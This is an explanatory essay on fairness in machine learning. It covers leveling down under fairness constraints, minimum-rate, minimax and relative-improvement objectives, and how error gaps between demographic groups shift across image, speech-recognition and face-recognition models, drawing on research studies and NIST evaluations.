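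One justification for leveling down is protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. The county meant the measure to be temporary, and gay and lesbian residents saw it as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could likewise lower a model's performance for the majority so that the company could not profitably release it until it worked for everyone.

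They conclude that these justifications rarely fit machine learning in practice. That seems right for cancer screening. Couples in Oregon could marry later, whereas a patient may not survive a missed cancer. A developer who wants to pressure a company could also publish the gap or refuse to work on the release, without making the program worse at finding tumours.

### Image recognition in 2022

Leveling down was common in the image-recognition research that Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. In one test, they trained models on celebrity photographs with a penalty for unequal true positive rates between men and women. When they varied the penalty's strength, accuracy fell as the gap narrowed, both overall and for the group that the model served worst. They found much the same with other fairness methods, which lowered accuracy for every group,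 and most for the best-served one.

This is worse than ordinary leveling down, where the worse-off group at least stays where it was. Zietlow and colleagues blame a mismatch between the methods and the models. Researchers had designed many of the methods for small models that make plenty of mistakes on their own training data. A developer can measure those mistakes and move some of them from one group to another. A large neural network learns its training images almost perfectly, so its error rate on them is close to zero for every group and there is nothing to move. The gap appears only on new images:

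expected gap ≈ |*V* for group A − *V* for group B|,

where *V* is the extra error a group suffers because the network learned from a limited sample.

The methods still narrowed the gap on new images, probably by damaging the network. A model that guesses at random has the same true positive rate for every group, so almost anything that moves a network toward guessing will improve its fairness score.

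Zietlow and colleagues tried to reduce *V* for the worst-served group instead. They identified that group using *held-out* images, which the network had not trained on, and then generated synthetic photographs to give the network more varied examples of the group. This was the only method they tested that improved performance for disadvantaged groups. They recommend judging fairness methods by the accuracy of the worst-served group.

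### Eight evaluations in 2026

More recent tests on tabular data had more favourable results. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adjusted the decisions of trained models, without changing the models themselves, using a Fairlearn tool that chooses cutoffs for each group. One constraint required equal selection rates. The table shows the gap in selection rates between the most-selected and least-selected groups, in percentage points, before and after the adjustment for three common kinds of model.

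| Prediction and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 32.9 → 1.1 | Not tested | 35.1 → 3.0 |
| School maths results, by sex | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 |
| Reoffending, by race | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
| Income, by race | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Use of health care, by race | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
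| Default on consumer loans, by income | 1.8 → 1.9 | Not tested | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Default on farm loans, by type of business | 0.5 → 1.6 | Not tested | 0.9 → 3.1 |

(The eighth evaluation used the bar exam data again, with similar results.)

The constraint narrowed the difference in 9 of the 14 cases with an original difference above 20 points, counting both bar exam evaluations, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases with an original difference below 5 points.

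Narla traced all five cases where the constraint failed to narrow a large gap to problems with measurement or set-up. The reoffending data used for testing included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so changing one person's prediction could move a group's selection rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the constraint narrowed the gap for all three models in both the reoffending and income data.

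The failure in school maths came from choosing cutoffs on data that the random forest had already memorized. Zietlow and colleagues found a similar problem in neural networks. Choosing the cutoffs on the memorized data raised the difference from 23.5 points to 36.3, while choosing them on held-out data lowered it to 0.7.

The evidence that constraints widen the gap when a model is already nearly fair is weaker. It comes from four cases in two sets of loan data, and in one of the three failures the gap grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. A gap close to zero can't shrink much, but it can easily grow by chance. Narla's advice to check the original gap before adding a constraint is still sensible.

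A narrower gap in these results does not mean that anyone received better decisions. In the second bar exam evaluation, the constraint removed 96 to 97% of the difference for all three models, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for two of them and by one point for the random forest.

### A ratio near parity and a wider difference

The farm-loan data show how a ratio can hide this kind of loss. Before the adjustment, gradient boosting predicted default for partnerships 0.65 times as often as for corporations. Afterwards the ratio was 1.04, so the two rates were nearly equal. Meanwhile, the difference between types of business rose from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

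The contradiction arises partly because the two measures compare different groups. The ratio covers only partnerships and corporations, while the difference is between the two types of business that are furthest apart. After the adjustment, the model predicted default for 16 to 19% of each type, so a ratio of 1.04 implies that partnerships and corporations were less than one point apart. The 3-point difference must involve another type of business.

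The rest comes from a rise in every group's rate. Before the adjustment, the model predicted default for about 2% of each type of business. When two rates rise together from such a low level, the ratio between them can shrink while the difference grows.

The rise matters more than either measure. Only 5% of the loans in the data ended in default. If a lender refused every business the adjusted model flagged, more than two-thirds of the refused businesses would have repaid. In the consumer-loan data, the same kind of model originally flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97 by raising the share of borrowers flagged in every income group from under 4% to about 40%, which is twice the actual default rate.

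Part of this comes from a change in objective rather than from the fairness constraint. The original models used a standard cutoff, while Narla set the tool to maximize *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy among people who default and accuracy among people who repay. When 5% of borrowers default, catching one defaulter counts as much as clearing 19 good borrowers, so any tool maximizing balanced accuracy would flag more people. Narla did not test balanced accuracy without the constraint, so the two effects cannot be separated.

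### Meta's housing advertisements

Leveling down also seems to have happened in a system that millions of people use. In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change how it delivers housing advertisements. For each advertisement, it now compares the audience by sex and race with the people who were eligible to see it:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of actual impressions|.

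An impression is one display of an advertisement to one person. If women account for half of the eligible impressions and 60% of the actual ones, the variance is 10%. Meta then adjusts its automated bids for advertising space to reduce the variance.

The formula contains only shares, so Meta could meet its target by showing an advertisement to fewer people. It also counts displays instead of people. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance.

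Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements, spending $20 on each advertisement, except that they labelled one in each pair as housing so that Meta would apply its system. The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The variance with the system was below 5% in 15 of those pairs.

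But the advertisements also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. The researchers looked more closely at six pairs of advertisements for a hair product, which Meta would normally show mostly to Black women. In four pairs, both groups compared saw the advertisement less when the system was on. Six pairs is a small sample, and competition from other advertisers may explain some of these results, because the two advertisements in each pair went to different audiences.

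Balance was possible without this loss. Imana and colleagues split an advertisement's budget instead, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a similar result in simulation. When competition between advertisers was strong, a fairness constraint made a platform's advertisements less useful to men and no more useful to women. Requiring the platform to show as many advertisements as before prevented this.

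### Forced and avoidable losses

Better engineering could have prevented much of the harm in these studies. But some loss is unavoidable if two groups must have equal error rates and one group's cases are harder to get right.

Suppose a program reads medical scans, and group A's scans are so ambiguous that no program can misread fewer than 10% of them. For group B, the error rate can fall to 2%. If the two groups' error rates must be equal, both must be at least 10%.

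Than proves a general version of this, which holds for any cost that is never negative. Let *F* be the lowest error rate that group A can have, *p* group A's share of the population, and *ε* group B's error rate divided by group A's. If *ε* is at most 1,

overall error rate ≥ *ε* × *F*.

If *ε* is above 1, the right side is multiplied by 1 − *p*.

The proof takes a few lines. The overall error rate is *p* times group A's rate plus 1 − *p* times group B's. Since group B's rate is *ε* times group A's,

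overall error rate = group A's rate × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*ε*].

When *ε* is at most 1, the expression in brackets is at least *ε*. Group A's rate is at least *F*, so multiplying the two bounds gives the theorem.

Than's theorem gives a loose lower limit on the overall error rate when the groups' error rates are far apart. If two groups of the same size have error rates of 10% and 2%, *ε* is 0.2 and the limit is only 2%. Keeping the whole expression in brackets gives the true overall rate of 6%. At *ε* = 1, both versions give 10%. Moving from the most accurate program to equal error rates therefore raises the overall rate by 4 points, entirely because group B's rate rises from 2% to 10%.

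This makes it possible to split a loss into two parts.

| | Group A's error rate | Group B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 15% | 4% |
| Best program for both groups | 10% | 2% |
| Equal error rates, forced loss only | 10% | 10% |
| Equal error rates, with avoidable loss | 13% | 13% |

A program with an error rate of 13% for both groups has an error rate for group B that is 11 points higher than under the best program. Equal error rates require 8 of those points. The other 3 are avoidable, as is the 3-point increase for group A. Group A's error rate is still 2 points lower than under the existing program, so a report that followed only group A would show progress.

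Even the forced loss occurs only because equality is required. A developer who dropped that requirement could offer error rates of 10% and 2%, which are better for both groups than the existing program's. The difference would narrow from 11 percentage points to 8, but the ratio of error rates would rise from 3.75 to 5.

The 10% limit may not be permanent either. Than proves the same inequality when the limit comes from the developer's choice of model, and a more flexible model could then lower it. More information, such as a second scan, could also lower the limit. A company that defends a loss as unavoidable should therefore show that it has tried to improve results for the harder group. A restricted model may also be unable to give each group its own best result at the same time, in which case helping one group can hurt the other.

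Than's summary of the theorem, that every decision rule is "either bad or unfair", goes too far. A 10% error rate may be good enough, and many people would not call error rates of 10% and 2% unfair if nobody could do better for group A. The theorem also puts no limit on demographic parity by itself, because a program can equalize selection rates at zero by selecting nobody, though such a program would be useless.

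### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a *minimum rate constraint*. The developer chooses a minimum *m* for some rate and then looks for the model that has

the highest overall accuracy, provided that every group's rate is at least *m*.

In the cancer-screening table, a minimum recall of 70% rules out the original program and favours the one that flags 70% of cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients. The leveled-down program also meets the minimum, but it is less accurate, so the developer has no reason to choose it. Only the leveled-up program meets a minimum of 80%.

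Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on the income records, where the original model predicted a high income for women much less often than for men. The usual method of enforcing demographic parity raised women's rate and lowered men's. By setting a minimum rate instead, they could raise women's rate to the same level without changing men's, or raise it to men's original rate. These results come from the training data, so they are better evidence that leveling up is possible than of how well it would work on new people. Leveling up also lowers overall accuracy more than the usual method does for the same reduction in the gap.

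Someone has to choose the minimum selection rate, and a bad choice can do harm. Approving every loan applicant satisfies any minimum, but a loan does not help a person who cannot repay it.

Minimums can also protect the better-off group. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, simulated a tutoring program that decided how much help to give students in two groups. When they told it to narrow the gap in knowledge and set no minimums, it did, but the group that was ahead learned less than before. When they required that neither group end up knowing less, the gap narrowed about as much and both groups gained, though the program had to give 9 to 14% more help. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well or better.

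Hounzinhin and colleagues call the version without minimums "leveling down." But the gap narrowed by more than the better-off group lost, so the other group must have gained something, and the change is better described as a transfer.

### Minimax and relative improvement

*Minimax fairness* directs all of the developer's effort to the worst-served group. Its objective is to choose the model that minimizes

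the largest error rate of any group.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* has the same form but replaces the error rate with the average loss, the quantity that training reduces. Rawls's difference principle rests on similar reasoning.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object that such methods treat one unit of error as equally meaningful for every group, even when one group is much harder to predict. They start from a baseline, such as always guessing the average, and measure how much of the possible improvement each group receives:

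relative improvement = (baseline loss − model's loss) ÷ (baseline loss − lowest possible loss for the group).

They then choose the model that maximizes the smallest relative improvement of any group. Zhu and colleagues used a very similar formula, the benefit ratio, in their study of semi-supervised learning, but to describe results rather than to choose a model.

A hypothetical example shows how these objectives differ. Suppose a simple guess is wrong for 40% of group A and 30% of group B, a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 1.3. A model built for only one group could lower that group's error rate to 30% for A or 5% for B. The groups are the same size, and the developer must choose one of four models to use for everyone.

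| Group A's error rate | Group B's error rate | Difference | Ratio of errors (A ÷ B) | Objectives that favour this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 points | 1.0 | Equal error rates; minimax (tied) |
| 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 | Minimax (tied) |
| 32% | 12% | 20 points | 2.7 | Relative improvement; minimum accuracy of 68% |
| 34% | 9% | 25 points | 3.8 | Highest overall accuracy; minimax regret |

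*Minimax regret*, in the last row, minimizes the largest distance between any group's error rate and the lowest rate that group could have had. The model with error rates of 32% and 12% gives group A 80% of its possible improvement and group B 72%. No other model gives both groups more than 60%.

Minimum rates, minimax, minimax regret and relative improvement all permit a gap to widen, because none of them includes the gap in its objective. Once every group meets a minimum, a developer may keep improving the model for the best-served group alone. Minimax permits any improvement for group B that doesn't harm group A. A gap that remains under minimax is at least not due to neglect of the worst-off group, since no available model would have served that group better.

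Relative improvement can even require a wider gap. If every group receives the same fraction *r* of its possible improvement, then

new difference = (1 − *r*) × baseline difference + *r* × difference between the groups' best possible results.

In the example, the groups differ by 10 points at baseline and by 25 points at their best possible results. Any equal relative improvement therefore widens the difference, and a larger improvement widens it more.

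Another weakness of minimax is that it ties the first two models in the table, although the second is better for group B and no worse for group A. Minimax gives a developer no reason to level down, but it does not rule out doing so. A developer can fix this by comparing results for the second-worst group whenever the worst group's results are tied. Han and colleagues use the same kind of tie-break for relative improvement when there are more than two groups.

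Relative improvement has the advantage that no group ends up worse off than under the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the models the developer could choose. Choosing the baseline would give every group an improvement of zero, so the model with the largest minimum improvement cannot give any group less than zero. This guarantee is weak when the baseline is a simple guess and would be stronger if the baseline were the existing product.

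Minimax regret can make a model worse for one group than guessing the average. Han and colleagues used age to predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota, where age was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white ones. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over that baseline and white workers −74%. Maximizing the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57%.

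The equal percentages may be less fair than they look. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers, it is about 10 units for non-white workers. Switching from minimax regret to relative improvement then makes predictions about 1.3 units better for white workers and about 2.5 units worse for non-white workers. Whether the switch is better overall depends on what the predictions are for and who is worse off to begin with, which the percentages don't show. The conflict arises partly because a single model had to predict everyone's income from age alone.

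None of these objectives rules out both leveling down and a wider gap, so a developer who wants to avoid both has to impose two conditions. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* does this by adding a no-harm requirement to the usual comparison between groups. Whether a model causes harm still depends on the baseline. Compared with a simple guess, the model with error rates of 30% for both groups harms neither group and closes the gap. Compared with the model at 30% and 20%, it raises group B's error rate by 10 percentage points and leaves group A's unchanged.

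## Successive image, face and speech recognition models

Comparing two successive AI models shows whether the people the old model served worst gained as much as others, though it rarely shows which of the developer's changes mattered. Researchers have run the most detailed comparisons on image, speech and face recognition, where they can give many models the same photographs or recordings.

### Household objects in Europe and Africa

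*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 image-recognition models on photographs that people around the world took of everyday objects. One collection, DollarStreet, has 38,000 photographs from 54 countries, and another, GeoDE, has 61,000 from six regions. For each model, the paper measured the difference in accuracy between Europe, the best-served region, and Africa, the worst-served.

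They then ranked the models by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that had been the standard test of object recognition for more than a decade. More accurate models did better on DollarStreet photographs from both Africa and Europe, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast on those from Europe. The difference between the two regions' error rates therefore grew. The ratio of Africa's error rate to Europe's also grew, because when two error rates fall, the difference between them can grow only if their ratio does too.

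How far it fell behind is less clear. Richards and colleagues report that the difference more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. But it was only about a sixth larger for the best CLIP model (17.0 percentage points) than it was on average for ResNets (14.5 points). ResNets are a widely used older family of networks, and CLIP models are a newer family that learns from photographs and their captions.

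Both figures can be right, because the test included tiny networks that were much weaker than the ResNets and had low accuracy everywhere. If the gap tripled to 17 points, it must have started below 6, and a model that recognizes almost nothing in either region cannot have a large gap between them. The gap tripled between a barely useful model and a good one. Replacing a typical ResNet with CLIP would have changed it much less.

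Even the smaller change is uncertain, because the researchers tested the two model families slightly differently. Most of the CLIP models chose among DollarStreet's own labels, but ResNets can answer only with one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers matched each DollarStreet label to one of those. The correct answer for salt was "salt shaker", for medication "medicine cabinet", and for washing clothes "washing machine". A ResNet would therefore be marked wrong on a photo from a household that keeps its salt in a bag or washes clothes by hand, however well it recognized what was in the picture. This probably exaggerates the gap for ResNets.

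GeoDE shows no such trend. Accuracy in Europe and Africa rose at similar rates, and a model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict its gap between the two regions. The gap averaged 5.0 points for ResNets and was 6.5 points for the best CLIP model.

The starting levels of accuracy may explain part of this. One network that Richards and colleagues examined closely was right about 23% of the time on DollarStreet and 65% of the time on the part of GeoDE they used. Scanlan observed that the difference between two groups' success rates tends to grow while success is rare and to shrink once most attempts succeed. Models' accuracy on DollarStreet was still low enough that almost any improvement would be likely to widen the difference.

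Better-chosen training images reduced the gap, but larger models and more images did not reduce it on either collection. Richards and colleagues used photographs from DollarStreet to retrain only the same network's last layer, which turns what the network has detected into a label.

| | Average accuracy | Difference between regions |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5% → 76.8% | 17.1 → 5.5 points |
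| GeoDE | 65.4% → 77.0% | 4.9 → 1.6 points |

The difference fell by about two-thirds on both DollarStreet and GeoDE, although the network had not trained on any GeoDE photographs. Some of the improvement on DollarStreet must come from learning its peculiar labels.

Richards and colleagues report only differences, and the ratio of errors may have changed quite differently. If the average error rate lies halfway between those of the worst and best regions, error rates on DollarStreet fell from about 85% in the worst region and 68% in the best to about 26% and 20%, and their ratio stayed near 1.25. By the same rough method, the ratio on GeoDE fell from 1.15 to 1.07. If the DollarStreet estimate is close, the network still made about a quarter more errors on images from African households than on those from European ones, but it made far fewer errors on African households than before, which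 seems the more important change.

### Speech recognition and race

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares nine openly available speech-recognition models. The oldest, Wav2Vec2, turns sounds into letters without using information about which words usually go together. OpenAI's Whisper models were trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, which provides that information. Five newer models, including two Qwen3-ASR models, pass the sound to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Most of that text is standard written English, so Ginjala and colleagues wanted to know whether these models would favour people who speak standard English.

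The comparisons by race and ethnicity used about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States. Everyone read from the same set of sentences, so a difference in vocabulary cannot explain a gap. The table gives word error rates for three of the models.

| Speakers | Wav2Vec2 | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.6% | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| White | 26.3% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Hispanic | 30.2% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
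| Asian | 28.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Native American | 27.3% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Pacific Islander | 30.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 32.5% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Difference, Black minus white | 15.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Ratio of errors, Black ÷ white | 1.58 | 1.09 | 3.03 |
| Ratio of errors, highest ÷ lowest group | 1.58 | 3.13 | 3.03 |

Every group's error rate falls from each column to the next. Between Wav2Vec2 and Qwen3-1.7B, the difference in error rate between Black and white speakers shrank by almost two-thirds, while the ratio nearly doubled. In a 100-word passage, Wav2Vec2 would make about 42 errors for a Black speaker and 26 for a white speaker, and Qwen3-1.7B would make about 8 and 3. Ginjala and colleagues call Wav2Vec2's low ratio "low-accuracy parity" because the model was bad for everyone, and they recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside any ratio.

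The change from Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen3-1.7B is harder to attribute to a measurement artifact. The error rate fell by 70% for white speakers and by 18% for Black speakers, and both the difference and the ratio between the two groups' error rates grew. This is an example of the case philosophers debate, in which everyone gains and the better-off gain most. The exact size of Whisper's gap is uncertain because the margins of error for Black and white speakers overlap, but Qwen3's gap is clearly larger.

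Even so, the last row of the table shows a slight improvement. Ginjala and colleagues' main fairness measure is the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest, and the two groups it compares can change from one model to the next. Black speakers had the most errors with both models, but the group with the fewest was Asian speakers with Whisper and white speakers with Qwen3. White speakers had the second-most errors with Whisper. An auditor has to compare Black and white speakers with both models to learn whether performance has shifted against Black speakers relative to white speakers. Medeiros and Costa ask this kind of question about women and men.

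The choice also affects the study's main conclusion about race, that adding a language model does not widen racial gaps. Ginjala and colleagues note that one of the newer models, Granite-8B, has a highest-to-lowest ratio of 2.28, lower than any Whisper model's. But if we compare only Black and white speakers, all five newer models have a larger difference and a larger ratio than both Whisper-medium and Whisper-large-v3.

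Four of the five also make more errors for Black speakers than Whisper-large-v3 does. Switching from Whisper-large-v3 to one of these four, Canary-Qwen, would lower the overall error rate from 7.8% to 6.6% and the rate for white speakers from 9.4% to 4.9%, but raise the rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, from 10.2% to 11.7%. The study's conclusion therefore seems too strong, though these results don't show that the language models caused the wider gaps.

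### Larger models from the same family

Three of the families in the study come in several sizes. Comparing sizes within a family removes some of the differences between developers.

| Change of model | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio, Black ÷ white | Ratio, highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small to large-v3 | 18.6% → 10.2% | 10.5% → 9.4% | 8.1 → 0.8 | 1.8 → 1.1 | 4.0 → 3.1 |
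| Qwen3-0.6B to 1.7B | 11.0% → 8.5% | 3.0% → 2.8% | 8.0 → 5.7 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Granite-2B to 8B | 13.4% → 12.1% | 10.0% → 7.6% | 3.5 → 4.5 | 1.3 → 1.6 | 2.5 → 2.3 |

In the Whisper and Qwen3 families, the larger model made fewer errors for all seven groups and narrowed the gap by every measure in the table. The larger Granite model made fewer errors for both Black and white speakers, but the gap between them widened, while the ratio of the highest group's error rate to the lowest group's fell. Its error rate for Asian speakers rose from 5.3% to 6.1%, possibly by chance. So better speech recognition does not always widen racial gaps.

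A summary of the gap can also miss a change in which group is worst off. Error rates fell in all four age groups from Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen3-1.7B, and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest barely changed, from 2.25 to 2.30. But people aged 46 to 65 went from the highest error rate, 11.4%, to the lowest, 2.8%. With Qwen3, people aged 31 to 45 had the highest error rate.

The difference in error rates between men and women shrank, while the ratio grew. Men's error rate fell from 37.9% with Wav2Vec2 to 6.8% with Qwen3-1.7B, and women's fell from 27.5% to 3.1%. On Common Voice, a separate set of recordings from volunteers, Qwen3-1.7B had an error rate of 8.0% for both sexes. A gap that Ginjala and colleagues measure in one set of recordings may therefore depend as much on who took part, and how they recorded themselves, as on the model.

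### Indian accents and invented words

Common Voice labels speakers by accent. From Whisper-small to Whisper-large-v3, the average error rate fell, as did the rates for African, Australian, Canadian, English and US accents, but the rate for Indian accents rose from 17.6% to 19.0%.

| | Whisper-small | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian accents: wrong words | 12.9% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
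| Indian accents: missing words | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Indian accents: added words | 3.2% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Indian accents: word error rate | 17.6% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| Canadian accents: word error rate | 6.3% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Difference, Indian minus Canadian | 11.3 points | 9.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Ratio of errors, Indian ÷ Canadian | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

From small to medium, performance improved for speakers with Canadian and Indian accents, and the difference between the two groups narrowed while the ratio widened slightly. From medium to large-v3, performance improved for speakers with Canadian accents but worsened for those with Indian accents.

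The largest of the three models was the best at recognizing words spoken with an Indian accent. It also added 495 words that nobody had said across 511 recordings, an error researchers call *hallucination*. About 43% of these words came from loops in which the model repeated a phrase, 48% were function words such as "the", and the rest changed the meaning. In one case, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

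A few bad transcripts can dominate such a result. Without the repeated phrases, the model's error rate for Indian accents would have been about 15%, lower than Whisper-small's. The 19.0% figure has a range of uncertainty from 9.5% to 43.5%, so the larger model may not be worse overall for people with Indian accents. It does seem to make a new kind of error when transcribing their speech. Readers can often guess a misheard word, but they may have no reason to doubt a fluent sentence that the speaker never said.

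A developer could fix this without making the model worse for Canadians. All five newer models added words at a rate of 3.1% or less in the same recordings. One of them, Granite-2B, had lower error rates than Whisper-large-v3 for both accents (10.4% for Indian accents and 3.1% for Canadian ones).

### Why noise can make a model look fairer

Ginjala and colleagues also damaged the recordings by adding background noise or echoes, inserting silences, or blanking out short stretches of speech. When they blanked out 30% of each recording, Qwen3-1.7B's overall error rate in the US recordings rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. The ratio of the worst-served ethnic group's error rate to the best-served group's fell for all nine models, by between 21% and 64%.

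Much of this is simple arithmetic. Blanking out speech removes words from the recording, which adds errors for everyone. Suppose it adds 30 points to Qwen3-1.7B's error rates for both Black and white speakers. The rates rise from 8.5% and 2.8% to 38.5% and 32.8%, and the ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.2, although the difference is still 5.7 points and neither group is better off. Lower-quality microphones could reduce the ratio in the same way.

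Milder damage can have the opposite effect, because one group's speech may stay clear enough to recognize when another's does not. Before the researchers added noise, Qwen3-1.7B was the most equal of the nine models by accent. With moderate background noise, its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. The ratio of error rates between the worst-served and best-served accents grew from 1.8 to 3.0.

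Inserting a silent pause a quarter as long as the recording more than quadrupled Whisper-small's error rate for African accents but barely changed its rate for Canadian accents, so the ratio between the two rose from 3.2 to 15. With longer pauses, the ratio fell almost back to 3.2. Long pauses also made Whisper-large-v3 hallucinate less for Indian accents but raised its error rate for English accents from 7.7% to 30.4%. The test had only 51 recordings of African accents, so the ratio of 15 is not very reliable. Still, a test in a quiet room may not reliably predict the gaps between groups in a car or a busy clinic.

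### Face recognition

Face recognition programs make two kinds of error. A *false match* occurs when a program matches photographs of two different people. A *miss* occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person, as when an airport gate rejects a traveller. Raising the similarity score required for a match reduces false matches but increases misses.

Much of the public debate about bias in face analysis goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that found unequal accuracy in commercial programs that guess a person's gender. Recognizing a person is a different task, and the main evidence on it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, NIST reported that most of them performed differently for different groups, but that in database searches the most equitable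 algorithms were also among the most accurate.

Seven years later, accuracy has improved a great deal, but the inequality remains. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) describes "broad durable gains" since 2017, with errors now mostly confined to hard cases such as very poor photographs and children. But most algorithms submitted since 2019 still have unequal false match rates. The 2019 tests had found higher rates among women, East Asians and Africans, and among the old and the very young. Grother gives the example of a March 2023 algorithm with a rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, a ratio of about 220 and a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

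The pattern of false matches across groups depends on the developer. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, which fits the explanation in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* that such gaps can arise when a group is under-represented in the training photographs. Misses have more to do with the camera, and can occur when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera isn't adjusted for very tall or short people. Better cameras could therefore reduce a gap in misses without changing the gap in false matches.

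NIST's tables are not well suited to showing whether false matches have become rarer for every group. NIST sets each algorithm's cutoff so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, so a better algorithm misses fewer true matches but has the same overall false match rate. The tables give the highest and lowest false match rates for any group, then several summaries of the gap. For example, if four groups have rates of 1, 1, 1 and 16 per million, the worst rate is 16 times the best, 8 times the geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) and 3.4 times the ordinary average. All of NIST's summaries are relative, so they would stay the same if every group's rate fell by 90%.

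The trend is better for programs that estimate age from a photograph, which NIST also tests. Average errors and demographic disparities are both falling among the newest programs, according to *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a May 2026 trade report from Biometric Update.

### From one comparison to a database search

The Security Industry Association argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that large ratios can mislead when errors are rare. It cites an algorithm whose false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1%.

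This is a reasonable point about unlocking a phone, where the program compares two faces. It is much weaker when a program compares one face with everyone in a database. If the database contains *N* people and the false match rate for each comparison is *f*, then Grother gives the chance of at least one false match as

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Suppose a shop checks customers against a list of 1,000 people, and the association's figures apply to every comparison. An innocent white man would have about a 10% chance of a false match, and an innocent Black woman about a 63% chance. The ratio has fallen from 10 to less than 7, but the difference has grown from 0.09 percentage points to more than 50. A sensible operator would raise the cutoff and accept more misses. (Some algorithms also do not follow the formula, and their false alarms stay roughly constant as the database grows.)

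The risk also depends on who is in the database, since false matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and from the same region. Grother describes a hypothetical database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate for each comparison is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group and 1 in 10 million within the larger one. A search for someone from the smaller group has about a 20% chance of producing a false match, compared with about 0.8% for someone from the larger group. The smaller group's risk is therefore 100 times the larger group's for a single comparison and 25 times for a search.

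NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, with one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. For West African women, the ratio was about 19. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If we assume that all false matches occurred within a group and adjust for the number of women in each group, the ratios per comparison become roughly 60 and 50. The algorithm may therefore have been almost as bad at telling West African women apart as it was with East Asian women, with the difference hidden because the database held fewer West African women.

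The absolute error rates are worrying too. Grother describes a cutoff for this test at which about 2 in 1,000 searches for Eastern European women produce a false alarm. At 200 times that rate, about 40% of searches for East Asian women would produce one. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer could avoid most of this gap by choosing a different product.

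Whether an error harms the person in the photograph depends on how someone uses the program, so the same ratio of false matches can reflect a burden in one use and an undeserved advantage in another. If the program fails to match an employee at a secure door, the employee has to try again, but a missed match in a visa check may help an applicant who is using a false name. A false match could get a casino customer free hospitality meant for a big spender, or it could contribute to a wrongful arrest.

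### When two error gaps move in opposite directions

Changing a program's cutoff can narrow one gap between groups and widen another, because it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a program's false match rates are 4% for group A and 1% for group B, and its miss rates are 1% and 0.5%. Raising the cutoff reduces false matches to 0.4% for A and 0.1% for B, and increases misses to 8% and 3%. The difference in false matches falls from 3 points to 0.3, while the difference in misses rises from 0.5 points to 5. An auditor could not tell from either difference alone whether the program had become fairer.

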